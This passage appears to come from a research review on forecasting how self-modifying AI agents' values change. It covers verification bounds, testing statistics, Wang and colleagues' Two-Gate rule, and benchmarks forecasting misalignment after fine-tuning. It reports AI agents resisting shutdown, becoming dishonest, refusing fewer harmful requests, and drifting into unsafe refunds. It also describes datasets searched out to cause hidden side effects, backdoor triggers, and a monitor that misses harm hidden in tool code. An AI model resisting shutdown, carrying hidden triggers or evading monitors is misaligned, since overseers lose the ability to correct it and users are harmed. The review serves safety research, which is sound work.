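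The argument is weak even against forecasts made with certainty, because a safety test doesn't have to predict what the agent will decide. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves can establish that its next move will be legal before it starts to deliberate. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that probabilistic forecasts will work, citing a theorem that they take to mean that anything controlling a system must be about as complex as the system. The output filter described earlier is a counterexample to that reading, because it keeps every output acceptable without modelling the agent.

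Missing data is a firmer obstacle to forecasting than either argument. Suppose the toy agent will learn from its users, and all of next year's batches will score either 0.4 or 0.8, depending on events that nobody can foresee. Everything known today is consistent with both scores, so any method that uses only this information must give the same definite forecast in both cases and will be wrong in one. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the training data in advance, or limit it by refusing batches that score below one half.

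An example from Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum involves both kinds of shortage. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might start painting the floor if it got hold of red paint. Its weights already determine what it would do with paint, and a developer could find out by testing a copy, but they don't determine whether anyone will give it paint.

### Proving safety without listing states

If P ≠ PSPACE, no method of checking finite agents can be sound, complete and fast in every case. Gumbau Mezquita calls this a trilemma and counts it among the reasons why no algorithm can certify that a general AI is safe. Developers can still choose which of the three properties to give up. They can give up speed by searching exhaustively, or completeness by using *over-approximation*, which replaces the set of states the agent can reach with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger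 set contains no unsafe state, the agent is safe.

Suppose the toy agent stores w in 300 bits and every batch scores at least one half. Checking its 10⁹⁰ possible states one by one is infeasible, but the invariant range from 0.5 to 1 described earlier contains every state the agent can reach from w = 0.9.

The method can raise false alarms. The overcorrecting rule, 3.8w(1 − w), keeps w between 0.1805 and 0.95. A simple checker might find the ranges of w and 1 − w separately, then multiply their extremes. This would give a maximum of 2.96, which is too high because w and 1 − w cannot both be large. Cutting the range into 30 pieces and checking each one brings the calculated maximum just below 1. Using more pieces gives a more accurate maximum but takes more computation. With ten variables, 30 pieces for each would make about 6 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

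### What random tests can establish

When an exact probability would take too much computation, a forecaster can give up certainty and estimate it by sampling. Suppose each of the next 300 batches is equally likely to score 0 or 1, and a complicated rule determines which sequences of scores make the agent lose its goal. To find the exact probability of that loss, a forecaster would have to count the harmful sequences among 2³⁰⁰. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether counting problems of this general kind have fast methods. But simulating 10,000 random sequences is enough to estimate the probability to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, no matter how many sequences are possible.

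Rarer failures take more tests to detect. If an agent fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

That guarantee weakens quickly when an agent keeps changing. Suppose each test applies a randomly chosen update to a copy of the agent and checks whether the copy loses its goal. After 3,000 successes, the developer lets the agent make 1,000 similar updates. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). That sum can be as high as 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, so the tests provide no useful guarantee. Even if the failures are independent, the goal may have only the 37% chance of survival calculated earlier. Keeping the sum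 below 5% would take about 60,000 tests without a failure, and twice as many updates would need twice as many tests. The calculation also assumes that later updates resemble the tested ones, even though each update changes the agent.

Testing every new version's behaviour works better. If a version answers 3,000 fresh questions without a failure, the result applies to that version regardless of what happened before. But testing 1,000 versions gives 1,000 chances for a bad version to pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the developer needs about 9,900 questions per version instead of 3,000.

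Even a valid result may be too weak. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. Random questions would also almost never expose an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a secret 256-bit password.

### A guarantee for any number of edits

Wang and colleagues describe a guarantee that does not weaken as the number of edits increases. Their learner receives examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution and picks a rule for labelling new ones. The rule's *risk* is its average error on that distribution. A family of rules is *learnable* if, given enough examples, the learner can almost always find a rule whose risk is close to the lowest in the family. The number of examples needed must not depend on the distribution.

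When there are two possible labels, a family is learnable exactly when it has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that cut a line at one point and give each side a different label can produce all four labellings of two points. They cannot give the middle one of three points a different label from the outer two, so this family has a VC dimension of 2.

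A self-modifying learner can change which family of rules it uses. Wang and colleagues prove that it remains able to learn exactly when the *reachable family*, which contains every rule in every family its edits could lead to, has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can move between infinitely many such families may be able to fit any data, including noise.

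Their *Two-Gate* rule keeps the learner within a safe limit. Before looking at a set of held-back examples, the designers fix one large family whose VC dimension is at most K. They also calculate a margin ε such that, with high probability, the measured error of every rule in this family is within ε of its true risk. The learner may make an edit only if it passes both gates:

- **Validation:** the new rule's error on the held-back examples is lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement the designers will accept.
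- **Capacity:** the new family lies entirely inside the fixed one.

The new rule's true risk is at most ε above its measured error, and the old rule's true risk is at most ε below its measured error. A measured improvement of 2ε + τ therefore means a true improvement of at least τ. If ε and τ are both one percentage point, an edit that lowers the measured error from 20% to 17% lowers the true risk by at least one point.

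The margin holds for every rule in the fixed family, so the learner can reuse the same held-back examples for any number of edits without losing confidence. Each accepted edit must lower the risk by at least τ, which limits how many the learner can accept. If the risk starts at 20% and the best rule in the family achieves 10%, the learner can accept at most ten edits.

The number of held-back examples needed grows in proportion to K. If a network with a billion weights has a capacity of about a billion, a margin of one percentage point would take on the order of ten trillion examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds suggest, but argue that a learner that keeps adding capacity can't rely on this.

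Their guarantee covers only prediction. They define the utility that drives an agent's edits separately from risk, so an agent could predict better after every edit while coming to pursue a different goal. Designers could use examples labelled by whether an action respects the original goal, but risk is an average, so an agent that disobeyed every request to shut down would still have a very low risk if such requests were rare. An agent's actions also influence which situations it meets, which breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution.

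As with the invariant proofs described earlier, the guarantee holds only if the agent can't rewrite the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest enforcing the gates from outside the agent, or allowing only changes that preserve the same capacity limit.

In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers propose testing directly whether an agent can still learn from correction. They compared a learner that stopped training at a set limit with one that continued well beyond it. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then raised accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first learner and 0.44 in the second. The reported spread in each gain is more than five times the difference between the gains, so this is weak evidence that continued training made the learner harder to correct.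 The test is still useful because a developer can apply a correction to a copy of an agent after each edit and see whether the copy responds.

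## How well are changes in real models' values forecast?

Developers can test an update on a copy of a model to see what changes, but only after paying for the training. A forecast would save that cost and could keep them from creating a badly behaved model. In 2026 several research groups tested such forecasts for a single round of fine-tuning. For agents that change over many rounds, researchers have mostly recorded what happened instead of testing forecasts.

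### Forecasts from the training data

Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench, a test with over 5,000 questions. Each question asks how likely a particular language model is to show more of one kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery, deception or resisting shutdown, after fine-tuning on a particular dataset. The questions cover 17 models, 16 kinds of misbehaviour and 32 datasets.

Ten of the datasets contain subtly bad answers in one field, such as business advice that praises poor plans. Six contain only correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and in ten of these, bad examples make up 10% to 50% of the data.

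To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after. The test for each kind of misbehaviour has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad option out of four, and the model answers each question 20 times. An increase in bad answers counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift the same model shows after fine-tuning on harmless factual data.

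The final test used five models and nine datasets that had been held out. The five models were the most capable of the 17, so the test imitates a developer who has to use experience with weaker models to predict how a new one will change. The misbehaviour increased in 95 of the test's 426 questions, or about 22%.

Their main measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

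| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about its own future behaviour | 0.448 |
| 17 leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier forecasting questions | 0.682 |
| The usual frequency of each misbehaviour, with no other information | 0.713 |
| Leading models, also shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
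| Chen and colleagues' decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

Leading models did little better than chance when asked directly. On a version of the test where half the cases were increases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. The decomposed forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. It uses four signals, all available before training:

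- **Base rate:** how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this misbehaviour. One language model samples the data and writes a report, and another turns the report into a score.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 misbehaviours.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the target model picks the bad options before fine-tuning.

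A *logistic regression* multiplies each signal by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Breadth has by far the largest weight. A dataset that pushes a model strongly towards one misbehaviour usually increases several, as in emergent misalignment.

The base rate alone predicts surprisingly well, but it is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between two of them. When Chen and colleagues compared cases of the same misbehaviour, the base rate scored exactly 0.5. Adding the target model's prior tendency raised the score to 0.70, and reading the data raised it to about 0.80. But when they compared cases with the same dataset, reading the data added almost nothing. They conclude that their forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and captures little about why two models respond differently to the same data.

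The forecaster's average squared error is 0.134. Predicting the overall frequency of 22% for every case would give an error of about 0.17, so the forecaster reduces the error by less than a quarter. That accuracy may be enough to decide which datasets to inspect first, but not to approve a dataset without testing the model trained on it.

### What the multiple-choice test misses

These figures describe forecasts of multiple-choice answers, and the filtering experiment mentioned earlier shows they may not carry over to conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's signals to remove about a quarter of the examples from a real dataset, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. Another model held 1,500 conversations with each version, and a judge scored how worrying its behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after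 training on the filtered data, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance.

Even in the multiple-choice results, removing the examples the forecaster chose did not always work better than removing the same number at random. Random removal reduced misalignment more for GPT-4.1, while the forecaster's choices worked better for two other models. All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so they do not show how well the method would predict the effects of reinforcement learning or a much larger dataset.

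### Forecasts from a model's activations

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They may reveal how the network will respond to training data that looks harmless to a reader. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use them to imitate training without changing any weights:

1. Run the original model on the training examples and record its activations at the end of each one.
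2. Average these activations.
3. Add a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions.
4. Use the resulting answers as the forecast.

They tried this on datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the thing it comes to prefer. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
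| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK. It got the direction right for Reagan but missed most of the change, and it got the direction wrong for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made New York almost disappear from the answers, so the method probably missed a general effect of fine-tuning.

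These results also overstate what a developer could achieve. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer would have to choose the multiple before knowing the outcome. In a smaller test using four of the Reagan examples, a multiple of 1 gave a forecast of 15.6%, while a multiple of 3 gave 0% because the model stopped producing coherent text.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predict which questions will draw bad behaviour from a model after fine-tuning. They measure how far a question's activations in the original model lie from the average for the training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Distance was almost unrelated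 to the harmfulness of the original models' answers, so it does not simply identify questions that draw bad answers even without fine-tuning.

That correlation describes groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, and averaging within groups removes much of the variation between questions. For example, if distance explained 5% of the variation between individual questions, the correlation would be about −0.22 for single questions but about −0.72 for groups of 20. Li and colleagues also show the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, although they found the pattern in many layers. A developer could use the distance to choose which questions to test, but it probably would not predict each answer well.

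Zhang and colleagues predict scores for individual questions. They fitted a formula to activations from before fine-tuning and scores from after it. The formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation on questions they had left out of the fit. However, they left out only questions, not training runs, and the formula needs scores from the trained model, so their result does not show that it could forecast scores from a new training run.

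### Forecasts from the first training step

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calculated how far the first training update would shift a model's preference from a good reply towards a bad one for each of 75 groups of prompts. The training data were either insecure code or the same code presented as teaching material. Nadaf then trained the model and measured the actual shifts at six points up to step 375.

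The predicted and actual shifts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 across the groups. The relationship between them was almost the same at step 20 and step 375. If small errors had grown exponentially during training, the forecast should have become less accurate, so this is some evidence against a short forecast horizon in this case.

The forecast mostly identifies prompts whose replies are easy to shift with any training data. It did not correctly predict which dataset would do more harm. The first update on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards bad replies than the first update on teaching material did. But after training, the insecure-code models misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of open-ended answers, and the teaching-material models in 4.5% to 8.0%. These results come from one model with 14 billion weights.

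*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds a similar limit in another gradient-based forecast, which predicts that harmless training examples weaken a model's refusals more when their gradients conflict with safety. In one case, avoiding the most conflicting examples cut the success rate of harmful requests from 83% to 54.2%. But training on even the 100 least conflicting examples left the rate above 52% in every case. The amount of conflict therefore helped predict how bad the damage would be, but low conflict did not mean the data were safe.

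### Data chosen to defeat forecasters

Forecasts that work on typical data may fail on unusual data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in ways someone reading them would not expect. The search found 6,575 datasets that cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. In one case, training on everyday questions made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

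Machine-learning researchers predicted the effects of 64 of these datasets. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours and naming any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over the researchers is smaller than it looks, because about 67% of the datasets make a model more likely to resist shutdown, and always predicting this would have beaten the researchers. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

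Ye and colleagues selected datasets partly for being hard to predict, so these figures don't measure how often forecasts fail on ordinary data. Forecasts do fail in practice, though. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

The search used a model with 1.7 billion weights, but 72% of the datasets also had the intended effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion. Surprising effects carried over less often. When all three automatic forecasters identified a dataset's effect, it appeared in every model 84% of the time, compared with 53% when all three missed it. Testing a dataset on a small model first is therefore useful, but less reliable when the effect is hard to foresee.

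### Agents that change over many rounds

A developer could forecast many rounds of change by measuring the first few and extending the trend, but this works only if the change is fairly steady. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the change in two kinds of agent and found that the decline was steady in one and sudden in the other.

The first kind learned by writing coding problems for itself and training on its attempts to solve them. The researchers tested two such models every ten steps for 200 steps, and both gradually became less safe. The published curves are smoothed, which could hide small jumps, but someone who had seen the first 100 steps could reasonably have predicted that the models would keep getting less safe.

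The second was a customer-service agent whose weights never changed. It saved a record of each conversation and used these records to decide what to do next. It behaved well until about round 60 of 100, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating between rounds 50 and 60, and it then began to offer refunds too freely. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have predicted no change. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions each time, so the exact size and timing of the drop are uncertain, but the logs support their explanation.

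Saved experience can also make an agent refuse far fewer harmful requests within a few rounds. A coding agent that saved lessons from ordinary programming tasks initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% after three rounds. Shao and colleagues report only these starting and ending rates, so it is unknown whether the decline was steady or sudden.

A longer experiment found a much smaller change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saved its experience of harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The agent kept reusing the same memory, so a single chance event early on could have had a lasting effect. The paper's conclusion that the decline in safety was not due to chance therefore does not follow.

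*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that harmful influences can stay hidden across sessions and build up over several rounds. Even a long record with no measured change is therefore weak evidence about the future, because an agent may already have saved something that will affect it only when a particular request triggers it.

### Comparing agents that change with agents that do not

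*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent that can modify itself with a copy that cannot. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and other records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first does five ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then block further changes and give it five new tasks that test whether it still behaves safely.

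Across three language models, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, while the unchanged copies failed none. The changed agents also completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies, so a developer who watched only task completion would have seen an improvement. In one failure, an agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

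Das and colleagues searched for tasks that the unchanged copy would handle safely and the changed agent would not, revising each task up to five times, so the gap between 43.9% and zero does not measure how often ordinary use makes agents unsafe. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but it still comes from a search for failures.

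The results also show that forecasts for one model are hard to apply to another. When agents could change only their memory procedures, those built on Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of the tests and those built on Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%. SEABench compares agents before and after a short series of updates, so it can't show whether the decline was steady.

Das and colleagues had more success forecasting over a much shorter period. They trained a monitor to predict from Kimi K2.5's reasoning whether its response would be harmful. On cases held out from training, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools, because the harm could be in a tool's code without appearing in the reasoning.

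Some aspects of self-modification may be more stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own *system prompts*, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model had nine runs and could end a run when it judged that no further changes were needed. Two Claude models stopped in all nine runs, while GPT-4o stopped in only one. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 rounds.

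Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts even as the wording changed. Someone who knew which model was editing itself could therefore have predicted quite well whether it would stop and which values it would keep stating. But Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and Mahajan and colleagues found that the two can differ.

### Which obstacle explains the errors?

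Each of these forecasts concerns a limited number of updates and a fixed test, so developers can get the answer by running the training and the test. Undecidability therefore can't explain the errors in any of them. It is harder to tell whether the errors come from sensitivity to small differences or from a lack of information and computation.

The errors seem to come more from a lack of information and of good methods for using it. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, compared with at most 0.653 for any leading model asked directly. At least some of the original error therefore came from failing to extract useful information that was already available. Training a copy of the model would give the answer directly. Forecasters have not yet found a method that takes less computation, but one may still exist.

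The customer-service agent fits two explanations. A forecaster lacked information, because they could not have known before round 50 that a customer would make that request. If a single refund was enough to change the agent's later behaviour, the agent was also sensitive to a small difference in its experience. Rerunning the agent from the same saved state, with and without the request, would show how much the request mattered.

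Ye and colleagues report that some of their datasets lost their effect when they repeated the fine-tuning. Small differences in training may determine the outcome, or the original results may reflect selection, since a search through thousands of noisy results will pick out some that were high by luck. Most of the datasets also worked on five other models, which suggests that many effects do not depend on the fine details of one run.

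AlignmentForecastBench can't separate the explanations either. Chen and colleagues estimate that resampling the models' answers would change about 2% of the benchmark's verdicts, but this doesn't measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained with another seed. If retraining always gave the same result, a perfect forecaster could reduce the average squared error from 0.134 to zero, whereas if the result often changed, some error would remain for any forecaster who did not know the seed. The benchmark does not show how much of the 0.134 comes from such differences between training runs.

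Repeating each training run with several seeds would help show why forecasts fail. If the runs agree but forecasters are wrong, better information or methods could improve the forecast. If the runs disagree, chance in training affects the result, and more study of the data alone won't predict the outcome of a single run. To test whether a small difference is enough to change the outcome, researchers would also need pairs of runs that differ by only one weight or one training example.
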